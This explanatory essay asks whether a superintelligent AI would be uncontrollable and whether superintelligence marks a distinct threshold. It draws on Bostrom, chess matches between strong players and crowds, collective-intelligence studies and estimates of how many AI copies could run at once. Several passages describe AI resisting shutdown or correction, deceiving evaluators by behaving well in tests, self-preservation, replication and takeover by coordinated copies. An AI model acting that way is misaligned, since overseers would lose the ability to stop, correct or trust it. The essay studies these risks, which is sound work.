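# Would an AI smarter than all of humanity combined be uncontrollable, and is superintelligence a distinct threshold?

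## What the claim says and what it assumes

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, from scientific research to persuasion. Many people who study the risks of artificial intelligence expect that nobody could control one. In the AI Alignment Forum wiki entry *Superintelligence*, TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Kaj_Sotala write that such a being is "likely to be incapable of being controlled by humanity". A stronger version of the claim is that an AI that outdid all of humanity working together would be beyond human control, and that reaching that level would be a break unlike any earlier step in the technology. A person can accept the claim about control without accepting the one about a threshold, or the reverse.

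The question is a near-term one. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its systems, according to *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, a post for the campaign group ControlAI (Bilge, 2026). "Critical" is the highest risk rating in OpenAI's safety framework. In the same year, AI systems proved theorems that had been open for decades.

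### How the bar moved

The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The comparison is with one person at a time. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so Good inferred that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Writers now call this process recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does more of that research.

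Good's inference has a gap, because teams rather than lone geniuses design modern machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom remarked in the late 1990s that a new computer chip took about 400 engineers. A machine that outperforms the cleverest of them has not yet outperformed all 400 working together, still less the industry that employs them.

This remark comes from *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), which gave reasons to expect superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. Like Good, Bostrom compared superintelligence with individual humans, defining it as "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. It could run on an ensemble of networked computers. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are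 not intellects and perform much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Under this definition, humanity as a whole was not a superintelligence, and an AI did not have to outperform it to be one.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* explicitly compares machine intelligence with that of all humanity. Its basic definition is ambiguous, because "humans" in "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" could mean each human or all humans together. But Bostrom also marked levels on a curve of machine capability over time, in a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) quote in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. The human baseline is the ability of a representative adult with the information sources and technical aids of a developed country.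 The civilization baseline is higher and equals the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. Strong superintelligence is a level "vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". As its capability grows, the system may pass a crossover, after which its own work contributes more to its improvement than its makers' work does.

This curve doesn't mark the level of the best individual, the standard used in 1965 and 1998, which falls somewhere between the typical adult and civilization. Bostrom also fixed both baselines at their 2014 values. People who use AI may be well above the 2014 level, so a system could pass the civilization baseline and still be less capable than humanity at that time.

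How fast a system would climb is a separate matter, which Bostrom expressed as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the difficulty of getting improvement out of that effort. Bostrom called the expression qualitative, since nobody had specified how to measure its terms, but it shows how a sudden rise could happen. Past the crossover, the system's own ability adds to optimization power, so improvement accelerates unless recalcitrance grows at least as fast. Bostrom thought an explosive rise was likely. Governments could try one response after another if the rise took decades, but if it took days they would have only the preparations already in place.

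Writers on superintelligence have never agreed on terms. Bostrom's *FAQ* (1998) mentions weak and strong superintelligence, while TerminalAwareness and colleagues call a superintelligence "strong" if its architecture differs from the human brain's, regardless of how far it exceeds human ability. Google DeepMind wrote its own definition in 2026, and several bills include their own. Two plainer terms distinguish the levels of ability. An individually superhuman AI outperforms the best single human in virtually every domain. A collectively superhuman AI, possibly made of many copies, outperforms the best that large organised groups of people, or all of humanity, can achieve.

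### Faster, more numerous or better

An intellect can also be "super" in different ways. *Superintelligence 5*, a post for a reading group on Bostrom's book, compares these to the ways one baker can be better than another, which are baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

Bostrom's speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. His example is a software emulation of a brain that runs ten thousand times faster than the original. It would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

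A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly exceeds that of any existing group. Bostrom imagined a planet with a million times Earth's population. If one scientist of Einstein's rank arises for every ten billion people, 700,000 of them would be alive there at once. Present organisations fall well short of that, and AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent* counts corporations only as strong examples of collective intelligence, not as superintelligences. Corporations are also slow. *Superintelligence 5* points out that an employee can react at once when someone steals chewing gum from a shop, but the company as a whole relies on procedures it worked out months earlier.

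A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person, and the quality of its thinking is vastly better. Elephants have bigger brains than people but lack complex language. An intellect with an additional ability as useful as language would be smarter than people by roughly as much as people are smarter than elephants.

Of these forms, the collective one fits the phrase "smarter than all of humanity combined" most directly. A single mind running at ten thousand times human speed produces ten thousand years of one person's thought each year, while about eight billion people produce eight billion. The fast mind would do better than humanity on long chains of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before, but worse on work that can be divided into parallel parts. Bostrom held that any of the forms could in time build the others. That may be true, but people could act before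 it happened.

### The argument in five steps

Set out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. Minds differ in overall ability, so that one mind, or one group of minds, can rank above another.
2. AI will outdo every individual human.
3. AI will then outdo all humans working together.
4. A less able party cannot keep hold of a much more able one.
5. People therefore lose control at a recognisable point, where AI passes humanity's combined ability.

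One conceptual question is whether minds can be ranked on a single scale from less to more intelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that they cannot, because for any formula that combines many skills into one score, another about as plausible will give a very different score. If they are right, "smarter than all of humanity" has no definite meaning as a comparison of total scores. The claim could instead be about dominance, which means being at least as good in every domain and better in some, and which needs no total score. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect AI to remain far above the human level in some tasks and below it in others, so it might never reach dominance. A narrower claim would still be possible, that a system could be far ahead in the skills that bear on control, such as breaking into computers or deceiving supervisors, even if it were poor at much else.

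Whether AI will outdo every individual human is an empirical question. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on these risks, does not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and says it would be moderately surprising if such AI were still two decades away. If AI never reaches that level, the argument is weaker but could still hold, because a collective superintelligence can consist of members no cleverer than a good engineer. Humanity could in principle lose to such a collective.

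The claim that an AI could outperform all of humanity combined is also empirical, but humanity's combined ability is hard to define because people have never all worked on one problem as a single team. It could mean what people achieve as they are organised now, or what they would achieve if they were organised perfectly, and an AI might pass the first level long before the second. If AI stalled somewhere between the best individual and the best organisations, companies and governments would keep an advantage over any one system, and control would depend mostly on whether they used that advantage.

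The argument depends mostly on the claim that the less able cannot control the more able. A definition of intelligence can make this claim true. Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments through the use of information. If escaping supervision is one of the goals, a system that is superior at every goal in every environment escapes by definition. But then the earlier steps of the argument have to establish that the system is superior in each environment, and people choose much of the environment in which an AI runs. In an example that Chilson and Schwitzgebel use for another purpose, a language model on a server in the desert without a power source achieves nothing. As a statement about the world, the claim is that a large enough lead in ability causes the more able side to overcome any advantage of position, such as owning the power supply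 and the data centre.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into premises and conclusions. In one comparison, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about forecasts and causes, such as how fast AI will become more capable and whether people can recover from failures. Yampolskiy likens permanent control to a perpetual motion machine, because guaranteeing it would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a single bug, while the system modifies itself. LeCun argues that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough, and that people will have AI assistants at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate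 them.

LeCun can grant that the more able side usually wins, because in this picture people have assistants helping them, but the reply then depends on those assistants staying loyal. Yampolskiy's argument shows that nobody can guarantee safety forever, which is weaker than showing that control must fail. The argument is stronger if people could not recover from the first failure. If the chance of failure is 1 per cent each year, independent of other years, the chance of at least one failure in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. But if greater ability does not let an AI escape, one smarter than all of humanity combined could exist under human control, and the first three steps could all be true without any loss to people.

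The claim assumes a distinct threshold, a recognisable level of ability at which the risks or the rules should change in kind and not only in degree. Whether such a threshold exists is partly a question of fact and partly one of definition. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, which attacks proposals for a ban, says that people who want one typically believe in a "sharp transition" to runaway superintelligence, and dismisses the scenario as a science fiction trope. Views in the literature on loss of control are more varied. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which compares definitions, found that some authors place the danger at the point where AI becomes more intelligent than humans and others place it at superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine".

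In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) reject the idea of a single point at which people lose control. They argue that control comes in degrees and at different levels, and that people can lose some of it to AI far below superintelligence. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) contrasts a decisive loss with one that accumulates over years. Even if there is no distinct threshold, people may still lose control. They would have no test score or date to wait for, so safeguards would have to begin earlier and tighten gradually.

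### Unpredictable, unstoppable, uncorrectable

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "uncontrollable", which covers at least three conditions.

A system is unpredictable if nobody can tell in advance what it will do, but people can still control some unpredictable systems. Nobody can predict every move of a strong chess program, since anyone who could would play as well as the program does, yet its owner can shut it down at any time. Yampolskiy's case, as an opinion piece in Scientific American presents it, therefore moves too quickly from unpredictability to loss of control. It holds that people cannot understand how AI operates now or predict its actions, even far short of superintelligence, and that this removes any hope of controlling it as it gets smarter.

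A system is unstoppable if people cannot halt it. It may have copied itself to computers they do not control, or they may have handed it so many decisions that halting it would do more harm than they could bear. A system is uncorrectable if people cannot change its aims or replace it. Bostrom, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), wrote that an unfriendly superintelligence would "prevent us from replacing it or changing its preferences". Operators might be able to cut the power to a system but not correct it, because it behaves well in every test and returns to its old aims afterwards.

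Control here means people's lasting ability to stop, correct or redirect a system. An unpredictable system can cause unpleasant surprises and still be under control in this sense. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, instead say that developers lose control when they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Their study covers only systems that resist correction, on the ground that recovery from these is much harder. They also repeat Yampolskiy's short proof that no system can obey every order, because it cannot obey an order to disobey. The proof is sound, but it rules out only perfect obedience and has no bearing on whether an off switch works.

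Chin and colleagues define control as people's ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A farmer who cannot cook, for example, fails to achieve the goal of eating even after a great harvest. On this definition, enough disruption can make people lose control even if no AI gains it. People might also keep control of the things they care about without commanding every AI directly. The definition usefully shifts attention from the AI to people's goals, but it addresses a wider question than whether people could control a superintelligence.

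Evidence that actual systems resist stopping or correction is still thin. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies of eight properties that could contribute to such resistance, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication (a model's ability to create and maintain copies of itself). Their overall verdict was "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the size of the risk. Deception had the broadest support. The two studies of replication gave opposing results, and the evidence on situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) was, on balance, against models having it. No study generalised well to real deployment. The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so those of December 2026 may show these properties more strongly.

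### Losing control and having bad goals

Good claimed that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (reprinted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*). That condition is about control, but six years earlier Good (1959) had emphasized the machines' goals. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, he expected either a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled matters, and wrote that the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

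Researchers today call a system aligned with someone if it pursues the objectives that person intends. Uuk and colleagues hold that a system perfectly aligned with its developers stays controllable, and that a misaligned one might still be controlled if the safety measures are good enough. They add that researchers dispute whether any measures could be good enough for highly capable systems. The claim about aligned systems holds only if the developers intend to be able to correct the system. A machine that robustly served human welfare would have good goals, but it would be out of control if it refused correction for the sake of that welfare.

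A takeover that ends in catastrophe needs two things: people must be unable to stop or correct the system, and its goals must conflict with their survival or welfare. If the goals are bad but people still have control, they can switch it off. If people have only lost control, the outcome depends on what the system pursues, which is a bad position to be in but not yet a disaster. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* records both the view that loss of control is itself a harm and the more common view that it is a hazardous state that may lead to harm. People can also do terrible things with an AI that obeys them perfectly, but that is misuse and doesn't require superintelligence.

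None of the five steps is about the AI's goals, so they are not enough to support the prediction by MIRI's researchers that smarter-than-human AI, if anyone builds it this decade, will bring "an unprecedented catastrophe". An argument by the philosopher Leonard Dung, summarised by Uuk and colleagues, does address goals. Dung argues that AI able to disempower humanity is feasible by 2100 and that competing actors will build it because they cannot coordinate to refrain. He argues that some of it will be misaligned, since alignment is technically very hard, and that misaligned AI will try to disempower people because doing so helps with a wide range of objectives. For this argument, the AI must be able to disempower humanity and have a reason to try, but it need not be smarter than all of humanity combined.

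Dung's last premise also links goals and control. A system with almost any objective has some reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, since both help it reach the objective. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Uuk and colleagues cite a similar mathematical result from 2021 by Turner and co-authors, which shows that for most rewards an agent could be trained on, its best course is to gain power, in the sense of keeping many options open. The theorem concerns optimal agents, and a trained system may be far from optimal. If the tendency carries over to trained systems, people will find a system with bad goals harder to correct, and the chance of bad goals and loss of control together is higher than the product of their separate chances.

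## Kasparov versus the World: one strong player against a crowd

An AI that outperforms every individual could still lose to many people working together. Chess allows a small test of this, because one strong player can face a crowd under the same rules. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then widely regarded as the world's best player, played one game over the internet against anyone who wanted to vote on the moves.

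### The game of 1999

Microsoft hosted the game from 21 June to 22 October. Kasparov played White and moved every other day. Four coaches aged 14 to 19 each recommended a reply, the public had about 18 hours to vote, and the World team played the move with the most votes. Microsoft (1999) counted more than 58,000 voters from over 75 countries. Far fewer seem to have voted on any one move, since Marko and Haworth (1999) put the voting at about 5,000 in *The Kasparov-World Match*. They estimated that 90 to 95 per cent of voters saw only the coaches' suggestions. The others met on a bulletin board, where 10 to 20 people became the regular analysts.

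Irina Krush, the 15-year-old US women's champion, used that board more than any other coach. Before the tenth move, working on a pocket chess set, she found a new queen move that attacked two of Kasparov's pawns at once. She tried it out on two grandmasters (holders of the highest title in chess), posted it on the board and e-mailed another coach to win support (Krush and Regan, 1999, *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess*). The move won 53 per cent of the vote, and Kasparov called it "a great move".

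Krush then kept a tree of analysis, a running record of each suggestion and the best answers to it. People no longer had to repeat each other's work, and voters could see the case for a move. She was weaker than some of the people advising the team, but Nielsen, in *Kasparov versus the World*, notes that she gave the forum far more attention than the other experts. Stronger players began to send her their ideas, including Alexander Khalifman, who won the world championship of FIDE, the international chess federation, during the game. Every move Krush recommended from the 10th to the 50th won the vote.

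Both sides used computers. World team members ran chess programs and consulted endgame tables, which list the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left. The programs and tables helped less as the game went on. After move 50, seven pieces remained: a king and a queen on each side and three pawns in total. No table yet covered seven pieces, and the programs of 1999 played such positions badly.

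After the game, Peter Karrer, a member of the team, computed a table showing that this position was a draw with perfect play. The World lost the draw on move 54 by giving up a pawn to free its queen, as Krush had recommended. The other three coaches had proposed two different queen moves, either of which would have held the draw. Even then, the win was very hard to find. It took up to 83 moves against the best defence, and Kasparov missed it in his analysis straight after the game.

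The voting system was failing too. On move 51 an inferior move narrowly beat the one favoured on the bulletin board, and some people boasted that they had stuffed the ballot. Microsoft replied that this was impossible, but one member then single-handedly produced 5 per cent of the vote for a bad move. On move 58 an e-mail delay kept Krush's advice off the site, and voters chose a move the analysts knew would lose quickly. At move 62 Kasparov announced a forced checkmate, which the program Deep Junior had found, and 51 per cent of voters chose to resign. He said he had spent more time analysing this game than any other, and called it the greatest in the history of chess.

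The best player in the world beat a group with no equal player in it, but it took four months, and the group could have drawn until eight moves from the end. Being better than each member of a group clearly doesn't make a player far better than the group. The crowd's size mattered less than its organisation. Most of the World's strength came from a few dozen analysts and Krush's way of collecting their ideas, and the other voters mainly chose between the results. If other tasks are like this, humanity's combined ability may be little more than that of its best-organised experts, and an AI would only have to outdo them.

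We can't conclude much more from one game. White has a small advantage from moving first, and nobody knows how often the World would have held the draw in ten attempts. Kasparov also did not play entirely alone. He sometimes consulted two grandmasters, and after the game he admitted he had been reading the World team's discussions.

Later games have had mixed results. Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, beat a crowd of about 70,000 in 2024, as Paul reports in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*. In 2025 more than 143,000 people with five coaches held Magnus Carlsen, the world number one, to a draw. Their organisation was fragile. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that on move five 35 per cent voted for a move that would have lost a piece, which fell only 700 votes short of winning the vote. Teams on the website Chessgames.com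 beat the grandmasters Arno Nickel and Yury Shulman in the late 2000s, but by then a program on a home computer could outplay a grandmaster, so it is hard to say how much the people contributed.

### When groups beat their best member

The classic argument for crowds is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that an odd number *n* of voters choose between two options, one of which is right. Each voter is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right with probability

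P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. If 1,001 voters are each right 51 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 74 per cent of the time. With 10,001 such voters the figure is about 98 per cent. The effect also runs in reverse, so that 1,001 voters who are each right 49 per cent of the time are right together only about 26 per cent of the time. A group can beat its best member in this way. Seventeen independent voters who are right 60 per cent of the time do as well as one expert who is right 80 per cent of the time.

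The independence condition usually fails. If all 1,001 voters copy one adviser, the group is only as reliable as that adviser. Much of the World's vote followed Krush. This helped for forty moves but lost the game on move 54, when three of the four coaches had better ideas. A group of copies of one AI would have the same weakness, because copies tend to make the same mistakes.

Voting is also a poor way to use a group when one member can prove the answer to the others. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin and colleagues (2006) gave people puzzles in which each letter from A to J stood for a digit, and they had to work out the code from the answers to sums. Groups of three, four and five did better than the best of the same number of people working alone, while pairs only matched the better of two. A correct deduction is easy to check in these puzzles, so one person's insight can become the group's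 answer. Krush's analysis tree similarly made chess ideas easier to check, as far as the analysts could calculate.

In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page made the stronger claim that a varied group can beat a group of the best individuals. In their simulation, 2,000 points lie around a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each agent has three step lengths. It tries each one from its current point, moves if the new point has a higher value, and stops when none of the three helps. The next agent continues from there. Ten agents picked at random reached an average value of about 94.5, while the ten best individual agents reached about 92.6. The best agents had similar step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places.

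Hong and Page also proved a theorem. In the limit it considers, the "best" group consists of many copies of a single agent that sometimes gets stuck. A large random group contains every kind of agent, and the theorem assumes that at any point short of the best, some agent can find an improvement, so the random group cannot get stuck. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the conclusion follows almost at once from the assumptions and shows nothing about diversity among people. The simulation doesn't depend on the theorem, but Patrick Grim and colleagues (2019) found that groups of the best agents can do better than random groups when neighbouring points have related values, so that skill carries over from one problem to another. Skill does carry over between chess positions, which may be why a few strong analysts mattered so much to the World team.

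Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) asked whether some groups are better than others across many kinds of task, as some individuals are. They tested 40 groups of three people in one study and 152 groups of two to five in a second, on tasks such as puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. One statistical factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variance in performance in the first study and 44 per cent in the second. In the first study, each group also played checkers against a computer. The factor predicted the results with a correlation of about 0.5, whereas the members' individual intelligence did not predict them significantly. Groups scored higher on the factor when their members were better at reading emotions and shared speaking turns more equally.

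Critics doubt both the factor and its independence from individual ability. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) reanalysed this and later data and argued that the factor explains little of the performance on many of the tasks, and that a few groups making little effort on every task could produce the pattern. In three studies with 312 people, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) found that individual IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues (2021) pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found evidence for the factor, and found that the way a group worked together predicted it better than the members' skill did. The factor now has reasonable support, but its relation to individual ability is still disputed. The groups were also tiny compared with a company, and none of the studies set them against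 a far more capable opponent.

### How much skill is worth a knight?

People facing a superior AI might have more resources, such as computers, money and control of the power supply. Chess players have long used extra resources to make up for less skill, by removing some of the stronger player's pieces before the game, which they call playing at odds.

Ratings give the trade a scale. In the Elo system, a player with rating R has an expected score against an opponent with rating R′ of

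E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R′ − R)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64 per cent, 200 points gives 76 per cent and 400 points gives 91 per cent. Kasparov's one win could therefore hardly distinguish a lead of 100 points over the World from no lead at all.

The formula can also be used to estimate a rating from results. In a 2025 tournament in Jerusalem, the engine Leela Chess Zero played without one rook against people with an average rating of 2166 and scored 71 per cent. That score corresponds to a lead of 155 points, so with this handicap Leela performed like a player rated 2321, a strong master.

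Leela is a free program that learned chess by playing against itself. Ordinary engines choose moves on the assumption that the opponent will reply perfectly, so they are bad at recovering when they start a knight down. The project's volunteers trained special networks for odds games, and these improved quickly. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), the grandmaster David Navara beat an early version at knight odds in March 2024, with six wins, two draws and two losses. In December, Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same, won one game, drew seven and lost six.

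The best players in the world now lose badly to chess programs in fast games, even when they start with an extra knight. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the odds programs on home computers, reported in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) that players in the world's top 50 had scored 4 per cent in 80 games with the extra knight, without one win. Hikaru Nakamura did much better, at 12.5 per cent, but still lost 13 of his 16 games. Kaufman wrote in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura then tried an extra rook and was surprised to lose again.

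Slower games are much closer. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman lost heavily at a medium speed. But Joel Benjamin, a former US champion, won a match with an hour per game, according to Kaufman in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). Leela took only about a second per move. The next day Fabiano Caruana, the world number two, played nine three-minute games at the same odds and lost by 8½ to ½. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) gives results at rook odds for fast and slow games.

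| Leela's missing piece | Human's time (minutes + seconds per move) | Opponent | Human wins–draws–losses | Human score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 + 2 | Nakamura | 1–2–13 | 12.5% | Kaufman |
| Rook | 3 + 2 | Nakamura | 2–5–7 | 32% | Kaufman |
| Rook | mostly 3 + 2 | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 9–11–39 | 25% | Leela Chess Zero |
| Knight | 15 + 10 | Lenderman | 2–2–14 | 17% | Leela Chess Zero |
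| Knight | 60 + 30 | Benjamin | 2–5–1 | 56% | Blass |
| Rook | 90 + 30 | Jerusalem players rated 1900 to 2463 | 5–8–18 | 29% | Leela Chess Zero |

The Jerusalem report estimates that playing slow games instead of fast ones is worth about 600 rating points to a human with an extra rook. In slow games, it estimates that a human breaks even at a rating of about 2400 with an extra rook (the level of an international master) and about 2600 with an extra knight (the level of a strong grandmaster). These estimates rest on few games, especially for the knight. The people who won in Jerusalem generally simplified the position into an endgame they knew how to win, and nobody won with an accuracy below 97 per cent, as measured by another engine.

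By 2026, a larger handicap was still not enough for most grandmasters in fast games. In a challenge described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Leela gave up its queen in return for one knight. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games, with three minutes each and an extra second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong came out ahead, by 20 to 14, after losing more games than he won on the first day.

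In 1999 a well-organised crowd played almost as well as the best individual, but today's best individuals lose to Leela even when it starts without a knight. It is therefore very unlikely that any crowd without engines could now beat a top engine on equal terms, so in chess AI is probably ahead of all humanity combined.

The results only partly support the claim that the more able side always wins. Skill can make up for a surprising amount of lost material when the less skilled side has little time and the position is complicated. But skill can't overcome every disadvantage. A competent club player with a king and queen beats a perfect engine with a bare king every time. Control therefore depends on how large people's advantage is, how simple it is to use and how much time they have to use it.

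### What the board leaves out

Both chess players see the whole position, so neither can prepare in secret. Hidden information does not by itself protect people, since the poker program Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player games in 2019. When there are many players, they can form alliances, which could help either side. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero entered an online league for Diplomacy, a board game where players negotiate in private, and finished in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game. Neither poker nor Diplomacy lets a player invent a new kind of move, as a side in a real conflict might.

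Chess also leaves out physical force. Leela cannot stop anyone from switching off the computer, and it once forfeited a game because a Windows update restarted the machine. An engine can be far better than all of humanity at chess and remain under its owner's control, because chess skill is of no use for resisting a shutdown. A system that was as good at breaking into computers or deceiving people could use those skills to resist. Xiong could also lose on the first day and learn from it, while people who lost control of a powerful AI might not get another chance.

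Chess engines once played much better with human help. In a 2005 online tournament that allowed any mixture of people and machines, two American amateurs with three computers beat grandmasters who were also using engines. The amateurs were good at knowing when to trust which program. Engines have since become so strong that a human partner has little to correct. Correspondence chess still allows players to consult engines, and nearly every game in recent world championship finals has been a draw, so any human contribution is hard to see in the results.

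Something similar happens outside chess. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when the person was the stronger partner and worsen them when the AI was. This is a problem for any plan in which a person approves each decision of a much more capable system, because the person's corrections may often be mistakes. People can still contribute in ways that don't require them to outplay the engine, as Kaufman does when he chooses Leela's networks, opening moves and settings before the game starts.

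## Millions of copies: from one superhuman AI to a superhuman collective

Kasparov was stronger than every member of the World team but only narrowly beat the team. The owners of an AI in his position could copy it. A society needs more than twenty years to raise and train each human engineer, while a company that has trained one AI engineer can start another in minutes. If the company also copies the memory, the new engineer starts with everything the original has learned on the job.

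In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect six advantages of digital minds, including copying, to grow as computers improve. An AI can take in and put out information much faster than a person, and today's language models read several books in seconds. More computing power speeds up its thinking, and its working memory can be far larger than a human's. It can move between computers, and its operators can copy it exactly, pause it and restore it from a backup. Copies can also share what they learn. Identical copies can even average the changes that learning makes in each of them, so if a thousand copies do different jobs, each learns from all of them.

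Faster computers would help people somewhat too, but people cannot merge their memories or double their number overnight. The argument is that if one AI can outdo the best individual, a few million copies should outdo any organisation.

### How many copies?

Holden Karnofsky gave a well-known estimate in 2022, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running it. Whoever trains the first human-level system will therefore own enough hardware to run a great many copies:

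copies running for a year = operations used in training ÷ (operations per second for one copy × seconds in a year)

Karnofsky assumed that training an AI takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. The operations used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, so the same hardware could run about 300 million copies for a year.

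The inputs came from a report by Ajeya Cotra that used the human brain, among other things, to estimate how much computing power such a system would need. Karnofsky chose values that fit an arrival date around 2036, and imagined a single system that could do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. The estimate is sensitive to these choices, and would fall to 30 million copies if each copy needed ten times as much computing power to run.

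Three hundred million workers would be more than a thousand times the staff of Google, but only about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expected the number to grow into the billions as the copies earned money, rented more hardware and found ways to run more cheaply. None would have to be smarter than a well-paid professional. Karnofsky concluded that the copies could defeat humanity if they coordinated against people, but in the post he assumed this coordination and did not argue for it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, similarly described powerful AI in a 2024 essay as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies that each work ten to a hundred times faster than a person.

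Training runs are still much smaller than Karnofsky assumed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that the largest one it knew of, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If each copy needs as much computing as Karnofsky assumed, that would be enough to run only about 160,000 copies for a year. But training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate they would reach 10³⁰ operations around 2030.

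Companies have also built a great deal of hardware for running models, which the original calculation left out. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated that a company like OpenAI could run about 7 million "digital workers" on the tasks AI could already do, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. A year later, a report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimated that all the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier agents at once, or billions of agents that use efficient open models. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking a series of actions, such as running programs.) AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts fewer but faster copies, with a leading company able to run about a million superintelligent ones at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using 6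 per cent of its computing power.

Hardware for something like Karnofsky's population may therefore exist within a few years. The assumption that a copy will be cheap to run at full strength is weaker, because many of the best results now come from systems that use a lot of computing power while they work on a problem. A company with $10 million worth of computing power an hour could run a million copies if each cost $10 an hour, but if each cost $1,000 it could run only 10,000, fewer than the number of people many large firms employ.

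High costs probably wouldn't last. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task falls by a factor of at least four each year, so a task costing $1 billion today would cost at most about $250,000 in six years and under $1,000 in ten. If the first system were expensive, people would still have some years in which copies were scarce.

### Google DeepMind's map of the road beyond AGI

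Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum, with AGI at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks and superintelligence far above that. To count as superintelligent, a system must reliably outperform a well-coordinated group of tens of thousands of experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. It must do so across virtually all domains, and in about a tenth of the time or less. For a group of 20,000, this means doing better than 200,000 years of expert work within one year.

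Like Bostrom's 2014 baselines, the date keeps the comparison fixed. Without it, people could in the extreme match any superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answer. The group is only about as large as a research field or a big corporation, but Genewein and colleagues allow it to draw members from the whole population and organise itself as well as possible. That is a sensible way to read "all of humanity combined", given how little the World team gained from its thousands of casual voters.

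Nobody could run this comparison as a test, since it would occupy tens of thousands of experts for a decade. Genewein and colleagues accept that people might not recognise a superintelligence, especially if they gave it only mundane tasks. This is a problem for any rule meant to take effect when AI becomes superintelligent.

How soon a system might reach it depends partly on the growth of effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the programs that run on it. The study multiplies three yearly rates from the past decade:

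1.5 (computing power per dollar) × 2.5 (spending on hardware) × 3 (efficiency of algorithms) ≈ 11

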